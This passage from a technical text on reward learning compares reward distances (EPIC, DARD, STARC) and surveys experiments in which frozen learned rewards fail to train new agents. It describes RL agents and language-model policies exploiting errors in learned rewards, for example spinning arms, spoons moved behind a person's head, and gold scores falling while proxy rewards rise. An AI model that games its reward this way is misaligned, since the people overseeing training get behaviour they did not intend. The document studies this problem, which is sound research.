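$$r'(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

The reward may also depend on the next state $s'$, and the triple $(s,a,s')$ is called a transition. Engineers use shaping to speed up training, for instance by rewarding a robot for each step towards its goal. Potential shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each transition, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and the potential $\Phi$ is a function of the state. Over a whole run, each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added, so the discounted total changes only by $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. Policies can't affect the starting state, so their ranking stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that any other kind of added term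 changes the best policies for some reward and some environment.

Gleave and colleagues therefore count two rewards as equivalent if they differ only by shaping and a positive scale factor. Their distance, called EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison), is zero between equivalent rewards.

### Building the distance

The first step removes the shaping by putting each reward into a canonical form:

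$$\mathrm{can}(r)(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma r(s',A,S')-r(s,A,S')-\gamma r(S,A,S')\big].$$

The states $S$ and $S'$ are drawn independently from some distribution over states, and the action $A$ from some distribution over actions. If shaping raises the potential of $s$, it lowers the reward of every transition out of $s$ by the same amount. The formula subtracts the average reward of those transitions, so the change cancels. The first term in the brackets does the same for $s'$, and the last term removes any constant.

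Take two states, X and Y, where arriving at Y pays 1, arriving at X pays 0 and the action makes no difference. Let $\gamma=0.9$, and shape the reward with a potential of 0 at X and 10 at Y. If both states are equally likely in the averages, the result is:

| Transition | Original reward | Shaped reward | Canonical form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| X to X | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| X to Y | 1 | 10 | 0.5 |
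| Y to X | 0 | −10 | −0.5 |
| Y to Y | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Under the shaped reward, transitions out of X average 5, transitions out of Y average −5, and all four transitions together average 0. The canonical value of moving from X to Y is therefore 10 + 0.9 × (−5) − 5 − 0 = 0.5, the same as for the original reward.

The second step removes differences in scale. It draws transitions from a coverage distribution $D$, computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two canonical rewards on those transitions, and converts it to a Pearson distance:

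$$d_{\mathrm{EPIC}}(r,\hat r)=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. With all four transitions equally likely, the distance between the original and shaped rewards in the table is 0, but it would be 0.38 without the first step.

The coverage distribution $D$ determines where errors in the reward affect the distance, much as the learning distribution does in the general bound on regret. If a state has zero probability in both $D$ and the averages, its reward has no effect on the distance. Comparing Alice's reward with the true one on maps without lava would therefore not reveal the problem.

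On a simple task with five hand-written rewards, a quick version of EPIC made 25 comparisons in 17 seconds, whereas Gleave and colleagues estimate that training the policies would have taken about four hours. EPIC can also detect differences that the rollout method misses. On a three-by-three grid, two rewards called Path and Cliff have the same best policy if every move succeeds, but the EPIC distance between them is 0.27. The difference matters if the robot sometimes slips, because the best policy for Cliff then incurs a small penalty to stay away from the edge.

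### The regret theorem

As before, $\pi^\star$ and $\hat\pi$ are optimal policies for the true and learned rewards. Write $P_t^\pi(s,a,s')$ for the probability that policy $\pi$ makes a given transition at time $t$. Suppose that some number $K$ satisfies

$$K\,D(s,a,s')\;\ge\;P_t^\pi(s,a,s')$$

for every time, every transition and both policies. Gleave and colleagues prove that in a finite environment

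$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\frac{16K\,\|r\|_2}{1-\gamma}\;d_{\mathrm{EPIC}}(r,\hat r),$$

where $\|r\|_2$ is the root-mean-square size of the true reward.

Dividing the condition by $D$ shows that $K$ is a coverage ratio that must hold for both policies at every time. This is stricter than the ratio $C(\pi)$ in the general bound, which uses the policy's discounted average over time. For example, if a policy always makes a transition at its first step and never again, that transition has probability 1 at that step but only a small share of the average.

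The proof follows the general bound, with $2K/(1-\gamma)$ multiplying the mean absolute difference between the rescaled rewards. Converting that difference to an EPIC distance multiplies the bound by 2, and undoing the rescaling multiplies it by at most 4, which gives the constant 16.

An expert's demonstrations may cover the transitions that $\pi^\star$ visits. Those that $\hat\pi$ visits are harder to cover because that policy depends on the learned reward. Finding out which transitions it visits requires training it, which EPIC is meant to avoid. Gleave and colleagues recommend choosing a $D$ that covers plausible transitions broadly.

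A uniform $D$ always satisfies the condition, with $K$ at most the number of transitions. For example, a ten-by-ten grid with four actions has 100 × 4 × 100 = 40,000 conceivable transitions (*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, by Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), has a similar example). Only about 400 of these are possible if each action moves the robot to a particular neighbouring cell. Restricting $D$ to the possible transitions lowers $K$ to about 400. Even then, if every reward is +1 or −1, the EPIC distance must be less than about 0.0003 for the bound to be below the largest conceivable regret. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing what regret depends on than for certifying a particular reward.

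The proof also does not match common practice. Skalse and colleagues note that it relies on an identity that holds only if the averages in the canonical form and the correlation use the same distribution. The averages draw the two states independently, so that distribution must include impossible transitions. Gleave and colleagues take the transitions for the correlation from real rollouts in most of their experiments, so the theorem does not directly cover those experiments.

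### The Mirage reward

Gleave and colleagues tested how much the choice of $D$ matters in PointMaze, a simulated task in which a point mass must travel around a wall to reach a goal. They collected transitions from a policy that acts at random, an expert trained on the true reward, and a mixture that switches between the two with 5% probability at each step.

They also designed a reward, called Mirage, to break their method. It is identical to the true reward except near one state, where it gives more reward than the true goal does. That state is far from the agent's starting point, on the other side of the wall. Random behaviour rarely reaches it, and the expert is even less likely to go near it.

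The table gives each reward's EPIC distance from the true reward, multiplied by 1,000, and the average true return of nine policies trained on that reward. A return closer to zero is better. The wall is in a different position in the test maze.

| Reward | Random rollouts | Expert rollouts | Mixture | Return, training maze | Return, test maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
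| Regression | 35.8 | 33.7 | 26.1 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preferences | 68.7 | 100 | 56.8 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| Adversarial, states only | 572 | 520 | 404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial, states and actions | 776 | 930 | 894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 17.0 | 0.05 | 397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

On random rollouts, Mirage is half as far from the true reward as the reward learned by regression. Yet policies trained on Mirage score −30.4, against −5.47 for the regression reward. On expert rollouts, Mirage's distance from the true reward is 0.05, the same as the true reward's measured distance from itself, which is above zero because of approximation error. The problem appears only on the mixture of expert and random steps, where Mirage's distance is 397. The expert steps often take the agent around the wall, and the random steps then take it away from the direct path to the goal.

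The regression reward is slightly wrong in many places, while Mirage is badly wrong in one rare place, like the reward in the one-in-a-thousand example.

To see how this depends on the visiting rate, ignore the canonical form and suppose that a mirage adds 10 standard deviations of reward on a fraction $p$ of transitions, independently of the true reward. The correlation is then $1/\sqrt{1+100p(1-p)}$. If $p$ is one in 100,000, the distance is 0.016, or 16 on the table's scale. If $p$ is one in 100, it is 0.38, or about 380. But a policy that settles at the mirage has a coverage ratio of at least $1/p$, which is 100,000 in the first case and 100 in the second. The regret bound depends on the product of coverage ratio and distance, which is about 1,600 in the first case and 38 in the second, so the guarantee is weaker in the case with the smaller distance.

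Rare visits also make the estimate unstable. Each estimate in PointMaze used 32,768 transitions, and about 72% of samples that size would miss a state visited once per 100,000 transitions on average. The 95% interval for Mirage on random rollouts is 3.49 to 35.2, compared with 35.5 to 36.1 for the regression reward.

The rollout method would have done better here, since training found the mirage in the original maze. Gleave and colleagues reply that any method that treats the reward as a black box, including the rollout method, can evaluate it only on the transitions it visits. The mixture worked here, but it required an expert trained on the true reward, and it might have missed a mirage elsewhere. A narrow $D$ can also make a good reward look bad. When Gleave and colleagues confined random rollouts to a tiny square away from the goal, the distance of the regression reward rose to 705, about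 the distance expected for an unrelated reward.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) studied methods that repeatedly revise a reward. It measured each revised reward's EPIC distance from a benchmark's own reward on rollouts of a competent policy, the kind of coverage that missed Mirage. Across ten robot manipulation tasks, the rank correlation between this distance and the benchmark score was −0.08. On a second set of simulated control tasks it was +0.08, and on individual tasks it was as strong as 0.4 in either direction. Narrow coverage may partly explain the weak overall correlations. Another reason is that a reward can be useful for training without resembling the benchmark's reward, and the revisions did improve the trained policies.

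### A reward that works for one policy and fails for the next

The two adversarial rewards in the table come from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which learns a reward from an expert's demonstrations. It trains a reward model together with a policy called the generator. The reward model learns to score the expert's behaviour above the generator's, and the generator moves closer to the expert's behaviour by training on the current reward.

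By the end of this process, the generators performed well. The one trained with the state-only reward scored −5.43, and the one trained with the state-action reward scored −5.05. Gleave and colleagues then fixed each reward and trained new policies on it from scratch. These scored −27.3 and −30.7, about as badly as policies trained on Mirage. They had chosen the best of five training runs for each adversarial reward, so bad luck in a single run probably doesn't explain the low scores.

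They suggest that the rewards are reasonable on the transitions the generator makes, but not on the different ones that a new policy makes as it learns. The order of events may also matter. The generator learned from a series of rewards that changed in response to its behaviour, while the new policies had only the last reward in the series. A good generator is therefore weak evidence that the reward it trained with can be reused. (Researchers have also run retraining tests on rewards learned from preferences.)

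Unlike Mirage, these rewards are far from the true one under all three coverage distributions, so EPIC correctly identifies them as poor. Surprisingly, the distances are 520 and 930 even on expert rollouts, where a generator that behaves like an expert should have kept the reward accurate. This may be partly because EPIC also uses rewards for transitions that no policy makes.

### Transitions that cannot happen

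This is the main objection in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022). The canonical form samples states independently, so computing it requires rewards for transitions such as crossing a room in a single step. A reward model trained on real behaviour has no such transitions in its training data, so its output for them may be arbitrary. EPIC can therefore create the same distribution shift that it is meant to help diagnose.

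Their alternative, the dynamics-aware reward distance or DARD, draws the next states from a model of the environment:

$$r(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma r(s',A,S'')-r(s,A,S')-\gamma r(S',A,S'')\big],$$

where $S'$ is a state that could follow $s$, and $S''$ is one that could follow $s'$. Most of the transitions in the averages are then possible. The exception is the last term, because $S''$ follows $s'$ and may not be reachable from $S'$. The Pearson distance stays the same.

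Wulfe and colleagues compared the two distances in Bouncing Balls, where an agent must reach a goal while avoiding moving balls. On random rollouts, a reward learned by regression had an EPIC distance of 690 and a DARD distance of 28 (again multiplied by 1,000). Policies trained on it did slightly better than policies trained on the true reward, so the large EPIC distance wrongly indicated a bad reward. They then trained a second regression model on shuffled transitions that matched the ones used to compute EPIC, and its EPIC distance was only 14. This is good evidence that unfamiliar transitions caused the first model's large EPIC distance.

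In Reacher, a simulated robot arm, EPIC ranked two learned rewards in the wrong order on random rollouts. The distance was 165 for a reward learned from preferences and 182 for one learned by regression, although policies trained on them scored 32.8 and 82.3 respectively. DARD ranked them correctly, with distances of 64 and 50.

Gleave and colleagues designed EPIC's canonical form to be independent of the environment's dynamics because a transition that is impossible in training may be possible after deployment, for instance if someone has moved a wall. Wulfe and colleagues accept that one could justifiably treat rewards that differ only on impossible transitions as different if the dynamics are unknown. DARD relies on the dynamics staying much the same, which is a reasonable assumption for the physics of a robot arm but less so for the layout of a building.

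DARD can be misleading when time steps are very short. In PointMaze, a regression reward had a DARD distance of 195 on random rollouts, compared with 15 for EPIC. The transitions DARD compares over such a short step all have nearly the same reward, so small errors in the model dominate the distance. When Wulfe and colleagues made the time step five times longer, the DARD distance fell to 16.

Nyanhongo and colleagues object that both distances are sensitive to transitions missing from the sample, and propose a version with additional averages that works better on sparse data. None of these changes would reliably expose Mirage, because they alter how the distance is calculated from the sampled transitions and their neighbours. If the sample contains no transitions near the mirage, the extra reward there does not enter the calculation.

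### Regret compared with what?

Skalse and colleagues raise a different objection. The regret theorem limits regret relative to $\|r\|_2$, the size of the reward function, but they argue that regret should be compared with the attainable range, $\max_\pi J(\pi)-\min_\pi J(\pi)$, which is the difference in true value between the best and worst policies. If that difference is one unit, a policy with one unit of regret is as bad as the worst policy.

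The two quantities can be very different, because a reward function can contain large values that no policy can influence. Suppose the true reward is 1 for going left, 0 for going right and 1,000 for a transition that cannot happen. The learned reward is 0 for left, 1 for right and the same 1,000. If $D$ gives the three transitions equal weight, and we again ignore the canonical form, the distance is 0.0009. But a policy trained on the learned reward goes right and gets a true reward of 0 instead of 1. The EPIC theorem still holds, but its bound is loose because it scales with $\|r\|_2$, which the 1,000 raises to about 577.

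Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen in every environment, so no constant makes EPIC a bound on regret relative to the attainable range. They also strengthen the original result by showing that EPIC does bound regret relative to the size of the reward for any two policies that the learned reward ranks in the wrong order, not only for optimal ones. This version assumes that every state and action has positive probability in $D$, so it has no explicit $K$, and the constant includes the effect of thin coverage.

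They propose a family of distances called STARC (standardised reward comparison), which treat rewards as equivalent if they rank all policies the same way in one particular environment. One member of the family starts with a fixed policy, such as acting at random. It replaces each reward with

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a,S')-V(s)+\gamma V(S')\big],$$

where $S'$ is the next state that the environment produces and $V(s)$ is the expected return of the fixed policy from state $s$. Averaging over $S'$ removes the impossible transitions, and the $V$ terms remove shaping. The method then divides each reward by its size and measures the distance between the results.

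| Distance | Regret relative to the size of the reward | Regret relative to the attainable range |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC | Upper bound, in any environment that $D$ covers | No upper bound |
| DARD | No bound proved | No bound proved |
| STARC | Not the quantity it targets | Upper and lower bounds on the worst case, in one given environment |

Because of the lower bound, a large STARC distance guarantees that some pair of policies would have substantial regret. Gleave and colleagues had already pointed out that no reward distance can provide a lower bound in arbitrary environments. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, every policy gets the same return and regret is always zero. STARC avoids this problem by fixing the environment in advance, so it gives up the independence from dynamics that EPIC was designed to have. The STARC guarantee is more informative when the deployment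 environment is known, but for a robot that will move between buildings, the distance must be computed separately for each building.

Skalse and colleagues compared the distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the STARC distance above. The averages in EPIC and DARD gave every state and action equal weight, so the experiment provides little evidence about poor coverage. In Reacher, which is continuous, they had to estimate the STARC distance from samples. The estimates ranked the rewards as expected, but the true reward was about 0.9 from a shaped copy of itself, when the correct distance is 0, and 1.7 from its exact opposite.

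Nyanhongo and colleagues object that computing $V$ can take about as much work as training a policy, which defeats the purpose of comparing rewards directly. Skalse and colleagues note that the policy behind $V$ stays fixed and that $V$ can be estimated from sampled experience. Sampling makes the calculation feasible in large environments but brings back the coverage problem. Random rollouts in PointMaze would seldom include the mirage, and a random policy's value function would barely reflect it.

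## HalfCheetah rewards that fail to train a new agent

In PointMaze, rewards from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning worked for the policies that trained alongside them but failed for new policies. Rewards learned from preferences can fail in the same way, even if people keep labelling new behaviour throughout training.

In Christiano and colleagues' method, people compare clips of the agent's current behaviour, so that behaviour forms the learning distribution. If the clips come in $n$ equal batches from $n$ successive versions of the agent, each version contributes $1/n$ of the data, so its coverage ratio is at most $n$. This limit does not apply to the agent's behaviour between batches or to anything a different agent might do.

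### Freezing the reward and starting again

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested how well a learned reward trains a new agent. After the agent that supplied the clips (the sampler) had finished, they froze the learned reward, trained a randomly initialised agent (the relearner) on it, and measured the relearner's return under the true reward. This required a known true reward, so a program chose between clips in place of a human, using the Bradley-Terry probabilities.

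McKinney and colleagues ran their main experiment in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with a front leg and a back leg. Its true reward combines forward speed with a penalty for large actions. They learned each reward from 2,000 comparisons of 50-step clips, spread evenly over 50 rounds. They varied how long the sampler trained between rounds, so that its total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps. For each total, they learned ten rewards and trained five relearners on each, giving 50 relearners per total.

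Samplers with more training earned higher true returns, but new agents trained on the rewards learned with them did worse. Someone who chose the amount of training based on the sampler's performance would therefore have chosen a worse reward for new agents.

### What the comparisons leave out

McKinney and colleagues suggest that the mix of clips causes the failure. In a dataset from one of the 8-million-step runs, the clips are concentrated at high true rewards, whereas a dataset from a 1-million-step run covers the range more evenly. With few comparisons covering the progression from low to high reward, the reward model may overfit to the high-reward region and guide a new agent poorly.

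The schedule makes this plausible. Suppose the sampler needs 300,000 steps to learn to run well. In a 1-million-step run, it trains for 20,000 steps between rounds, so about 15 rounds, or 600 comparisons, take place while it is learning. In an 8-million-step run, it trains for 160,000 steps between rounds, so only about two rounds, or 80 comparisons, take place in that period.

The data support this explanation but don't prove it. The two example datasets differ in the predicted direction, and the number of comparisons was the same throughout. But a longer run also lets the sampler optimise each version of the reward harder, and the experiment did not vary the mix of clips alone. A more direct test would be to add clips of slow running to an 8-million-step dataset and refit the reward.

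The cause of the relearner's failure is also unclear. The learned reward may be highest for some bad behaviour, as in the one-in-a-thousand example, or it may be highest for the right behaviour but the relearner never gets there. In the second case, suppose the true reward equals speed, from 0 to 10, and the comparisons cover only speeds from 8 to 10. The learned reward is correct in that range and arbitrary below it, for instance 5 at a standstill and 2 at a speed of 3. The sampler is unaffected because it already runs fast. An untrained relearner loses reward as soon as it starts to move, so it may learn to stand still.

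The general regret bound assumes that the trained policy maximises the learned reward, so it drops the middle bracket, $\hat J(\pi^\star)-\hat J(\hat\pi)$, and does not cover this second case. Here the bracket is 10 − 5 = 5, half of the total regret of 10. The other half arises because the learned reward for standing still is too high.

Comparing the relearner's learned return with that of a good policy can separate the two cases. If the relearner's is higher, the reward is wrong. If it is lower, training has failed to find behaviour that the reward rates more highly. The HalfCheetah results of McKinney and colleagues are true returns, so they cannot show which case applies.

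### Two rooms and a doorway

McKinney and colleagues also studied a 20-by-20 grid in which a wall with a two-cell gap separates an inside room from an outside room. The agent earns reward for staying inside. The grid is small enough that they could solve almost exactly for the best policy under the learned reward instead of training a relearner by trial and error. Any failure therefore had to come from the reward, not from a relearner getting stuck during training.

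The samplers usually stayed in the inside room, so the clips often contained too little of the outside room to constrain the reward there. Across 20 random seeds, some relearners trained on a single reward network did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with returns close to zero. The failures occurred when the network gave an unvisited cell a higher reward than any cell the sampler had visited. McKinney and colleagues call these errors reward delusions.

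The network's input helps to explain them. Each cell has its own input, which is 1 when the agent is in that cell and 0 otherwise. If a cell never appears in a clip, training never adjusts the weights attached to its input, so they keep their random starting values. Training still changes the later layers, so the cell's reward comes from passing those random values through layers fitted to other cells.

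When McKinney and colleagues averaged the rewards of five networks, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers performed about the same with one network as with five, so comparing their scores would not have revealed the relearners' improvement.

A rough calculation shows why averaging can have such a large effect. Suppose the clips miss 200 outside cells, and a network gives each of them an independent random reward with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the best inside cell has a reward of 2.5, there is a 71% chance that at least one outside cell has a higher reward. Averaging five networks with independent errors cuts the standard deviation to 0.45 and the chance to about two in a million. If half of the variance is common to all five networks, the chance falls only to 12%. The benefit of an ensemble therefore depends on its members making different mistakes. Ensembles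 of language reward models have reduced reward hacking but not eliminated it.

In a test on a ten-by-ten grid with a single rewarding corner, more sampler training did not make relearners worse. Both agents improved at first and then levelled off. McKinney and colleagues suggest that a sampler in a task this simple either finds the best policy in every round or fails to explore at all, which makes a gradual decline unlikely. The result is also consistent with the HalfCheetah relearners getting stuck on the way to good behaviour, since a relearner that solves the grid directly cannot get stuck partway.

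The EPIC distance between the learned and true rewards started to rise in this grid after 400,000 steps. The reward was getting worse by that measure, but in places that did not affect the relearner.

### High accuracy and the wrong behaviour

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) compared returns under both rewards. They added different amounts of random action to an expert policy to produce good and bad behaviour, then fitted a reward to simulated preferences between the resulting runs. They then held this reward fixed and trained a new agent on it.

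In the table, the first number in each pair is for this new agent and the second is for an agent trained on the true reward. Accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons that the learned reward predicts correctly. The small HalfCheetah dataset had 780 comparisons, and every other row used 52,326.

| Task | Accuracy | Learned return | True return | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 95.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
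| Feeding | 97.6% | 277 / 124 | −27 / 129 | 60% / 99% |
| Itch scratching | 93.3% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47 / 248 | 1% / 97% |
| HalfCheetah, small dataset | 97.1% | 1,608 / 1,101 | 1,627 / 3,447 | 40% / 86% |
| HalfCheetah, large dataset | 99.7% | 191 / 816 | 1,237 / 3,447 | 33% / 86% |

In the first four rows, the new agent has a higher learned return but a lower true return than the agent trained on the true reward, so the learned reward is wrong. In the last row, the agent trained on the true reward has the higher return under both rewards, so the learned reward ranks the two policies correctly and the new agent failed to find the better one. A new agent's low true return on HalfCheetah is therefore not enough to show that the learned reward is highest in the wrong place.

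Tien and colleagues attribute the wrong rewards to causal confusion, in which a model relies on something that only correlates with the real cause in its data. In the feeding task, a robot brings a spoon to a person's mouth. In almost all the data, the spoon is in front of the face, where a smaller signed distance to the mouth means a better position. The reward model learned to favour a smaller signed distance instead of a smaller absolute distance. The new agent moved the spoon towards the head and even behind it, where the signed distance is negative and the learned reward is higher.

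In Reacher, the robot arm must touch a target. The arm's rotation speed has no direct effect on the true reward but correlates slightly with it in the data. The learned reward therefore rises slightly with speed, and the new agent folds its arm and spins. It spins much faster than any arm in the data, so even a slight effect of speed adds up to a large learned reward. Removing the irrelevant inputs improved the policy considerably. Removing inputs did not help in the feeding task, because the distance to the mouth is a real cause of the reward and has to remain an input.

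Noise in the preferences made the shift harder to see. In the feeding task, the reward learned from noisy preferences was closer to the true reward on the training data than the reward learned from noise-free ones (EPIC distances of 0.136 and 0.165). On the states visited during policy training, it was farther from the true reward (0.164 and 0.130).

### Labels from too early and rewards from too late

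Earlier experiments had suggested that the timing of the labels matters. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues tried collecting every comparison at the start of training, when the agent had learned little, but the agent performed poorly. They explained that the distribution of situations the agent encounters changes during training, so the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events.

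Those labels covered a beginner's behaviour but not a skilled agent's, which is the opposite of the gap McKinney and colleagues describe. An agent trained from scratch needs a reward that is right for both kinds of behaviour and for the stages in between.

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues ran an early version of the retraining test on nine games. They learned rewards online with up to 6,800 labels, 500 of them at the start, and used human demonstrations to help the agent explore. They then froze the reward model from the best run of each game and trained a new agent on it. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original in any game, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, even though a finished reward model ought to make learning easier than one that is still changing.

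In these three games, the learned return rose steeply while the game score collapsed, so the new agents were exploiting errors in the reward. The same errors could have appeared during online training, but a labeller would have marked the bad behaviour down once it became common. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only with frozen rewards. During online training, the score sometimes dropped temporarily while the learned reward increased, especially when the labels were noisy.

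However, online labels do not completely solve the problem. In each of 50 rounds, Tien and colleagues added comparisons involving ten new runs of the latest policy and refined both the reward and the policy. The learned reward was still wrong, even though it predicted preferences accurately on test data.

### Asking about behaviour that has not happened

If the agent's own behaviour leaves gaps, a learner can ask about behaviour that no agent has produced. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, first train a model of the environment on exploratory data, then use it to construct trajectories for a person to label. Each trajectory $\tau$ maximises

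$$J(\tau)+\lambda\log p(\tau),$$

where $J$ measures how useful the labels would be and $p$ is the trajectory's probability under the model of the environment. (This $\lambda$ is not the KL penalty weight, though it also sets the price of unusual behaviour.) The method uses four versions of $J$. They favour trajectories on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees, those with high predicted reward, those with low predicted reward, and those unlike anything labelled so far. Searching for high predicted reward plays much the same role as the retraining test, since it can find a loophole before an agent does.

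Reddy and colleagues tried this on a simple navigation task. During training the agent started near the goal and far from a trap, so it rarely visited the trap. In the test it started in the opposite corner and had to steer around the trap. Agents trained on rewards learned from the agent's own behaviour never succeeded, and they fell into the trap 75% of the time. With hypothetical queries, the reward model correctly classified every unsafe state and the agent never entered the trap.

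The researchers designed this task so that unrealistic queries ($\lambda=0$) should succeed and strictly feasible ones fail. Feasible queries worked best in a car-racing game with the same starting conditions in training and testing, partly because people may find unrealistic images hard to judge. Simulated users provided all the labels in these experiments. McKinney and colleagues add that the approach needs a model of the environment, and that it was tested with direct reward labels instead of the more common pairwise comparisons.

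### Recent retraining tests

No one seems to have published a replication of the HalfCheetah experiment. The nearest recent test is by Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. They start from a flawed, handwritten reward and learn a correction from simulated preferences. Each preference compares a run of the current policy with a run of a reference policy, which may be mediocre.

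Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then froze the repaired rewards and trained new policies with different random seeds. In simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and insulin dosing, the new policies were close to optimal. Training for longer than during the repair maintained or improved performance in the traffic and pandemic tasks, but eventually worsened it in the insulin task. They therefore recommend training new policies for the same number of steps as during the repair. This limits how hard a policy optimises the reward, but does not correct the reward errors that appear with longer training.

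The hand-written starting point may explain the contrast with HalfCheetah, because it gives sensible values to many situations that no comparison covers. The tasks and algorithms also differ, so these results do not show which difference is responsible.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) includes a test in which the reward model stays fixed after an initial phase while the policy continues to train. A fixed model was enough when it already captured the true reward, but otherwise the policy could exploit the model's errors. In the worst run, the predicted return rose far above any achievable true return while true performance collapsed.

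### Does the reward have to work for anyone else?

McKinney and colleagues concede that relearning failures may not matter to someone who only wants a passable policy for the exact training environment, since that person can keep the sampler and discard the reward. But they think such a method learns a policy with the help of preferences and should not count as learning a reward.

There is a stronger case for specialised rewards. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues that labelling behaviour far from the current policy wastes people's time, and that a limited number of labels is better used to make the reward precise for the policy's current behaviour. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that retraining a reward model on verified outputs of an image-captioning policy made it better at selecting captions but less accurate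 on a general benchmark. It advises testing a reward model on how well it picks the best sample from one's own policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) notes similar evidence from language models, where a more accurate reward model does not always train a better policy.

These arguments are persuasive if new labels continue to arrive and nobody reuses the reward. They are weaker if a developer later wants to train a larger model, use a better algorithm or move to a new environment, which are among the main reasons for learning a reward. Language model developers also usually finish training the reward model before they train the policy on it, so the policy gets no corrections from new labels during training.

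A language model, however, does not start from random weights. Its first outputs usually resemble the labelled ones, so it has less need for a reward that can guide an untrained policy. In that respect, the HalfCheetah test is harsher than ordinary practice. A fixed reward can also remain usable as the policy changes. In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), a language model trained on a frozen reward for 300 steps, without an answer checker, as steadily as a supervised baseline. The more common danger for language models comes later in training, when the policy moves beyond the best outputs people have labelled.

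## Language reward models whose true reward rises and then falls

Researchers need to know the true reward throughout training to find when further optimisation starts to lower it. Human judgements on that scale are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its score as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate the gold model, then optimised policies against the smaller models.

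The starting policy was a 1.2-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, fine-tuned on human-written answers to instructions. It generated pairs of responses to the same prompt, so its output was the learning distribution. The response with the higher gold score always counted as the preferred one, so the 100,000 comparisons had no random labelling errors. The researchers held back 10% of them for testing.

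As optimisation continued, the learned reward kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimisation. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reproduced the pattern with openly available models. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports it for rewards based on written criteria. In a run on medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and later fell to about 28%, while the training score climbed to 72%. The gold score came from a different set of questions, which may explain part of the gap between the two scores but not why the gold score fell as the training score rose.

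### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to optimise a learned reward and requires no further training. It draws $n$ responses from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. A larger $n$ optimises that reward more strongly.

The KL divergence from the starting policy has a simple formula if every individual response is very unlikely. Let $u$ be the share of the starting policy's output that has a lower learned reward than a given response. For a single random response, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$, its density is $nu^{n-1}$, so

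$$\mathrm{KL}=\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The best of 1,000 responses is about 5.9 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) from the starting policy, and the best of 60,000 is about 10. The density never exceeds $n$, so the coverage ratio is at most $n$. In the one-in-a-thousand example, the bad output is returned 1% of the time by best-of-10 and 63% of the time by best-of-1,000.

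Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is in general only an upper bound. If a model has two equally likely answers, the true divergence cannot exceed $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. They also proved that the formula exceeds the true divergence by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, where $\delta$ is the probability of the likeliest response. At $n=1{,}000$, this guarantees an error below 0.1 nats only if no response has a probability above about one in 20 million. Long answers can easily meet this condition, but one-word answers may not.

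Gao and colleagues illustrate best-of-n selection with a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 responses is the correct answer, a sponge, with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 is a sentence about a tornado, with a higher learned reward but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 is a sentence about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. Gold scores on single prompts are erratic like this, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many prompts. The gold model also scores the pothole sentence above the correct answer, so it is an imperfect substitute for a person.

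### The two fitted laws

Gao and colleagues express the average gold score as a function of $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, with the score of the starting policy set to zero. The square root makes sense because, for a small change in the policy, KL divergence grows with the square of the change while reward grows in proportion to it. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) had found that the learned reward rises roughly linearly with $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$.

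For best-of-n and for reinforcement learning, the fitted laws are

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

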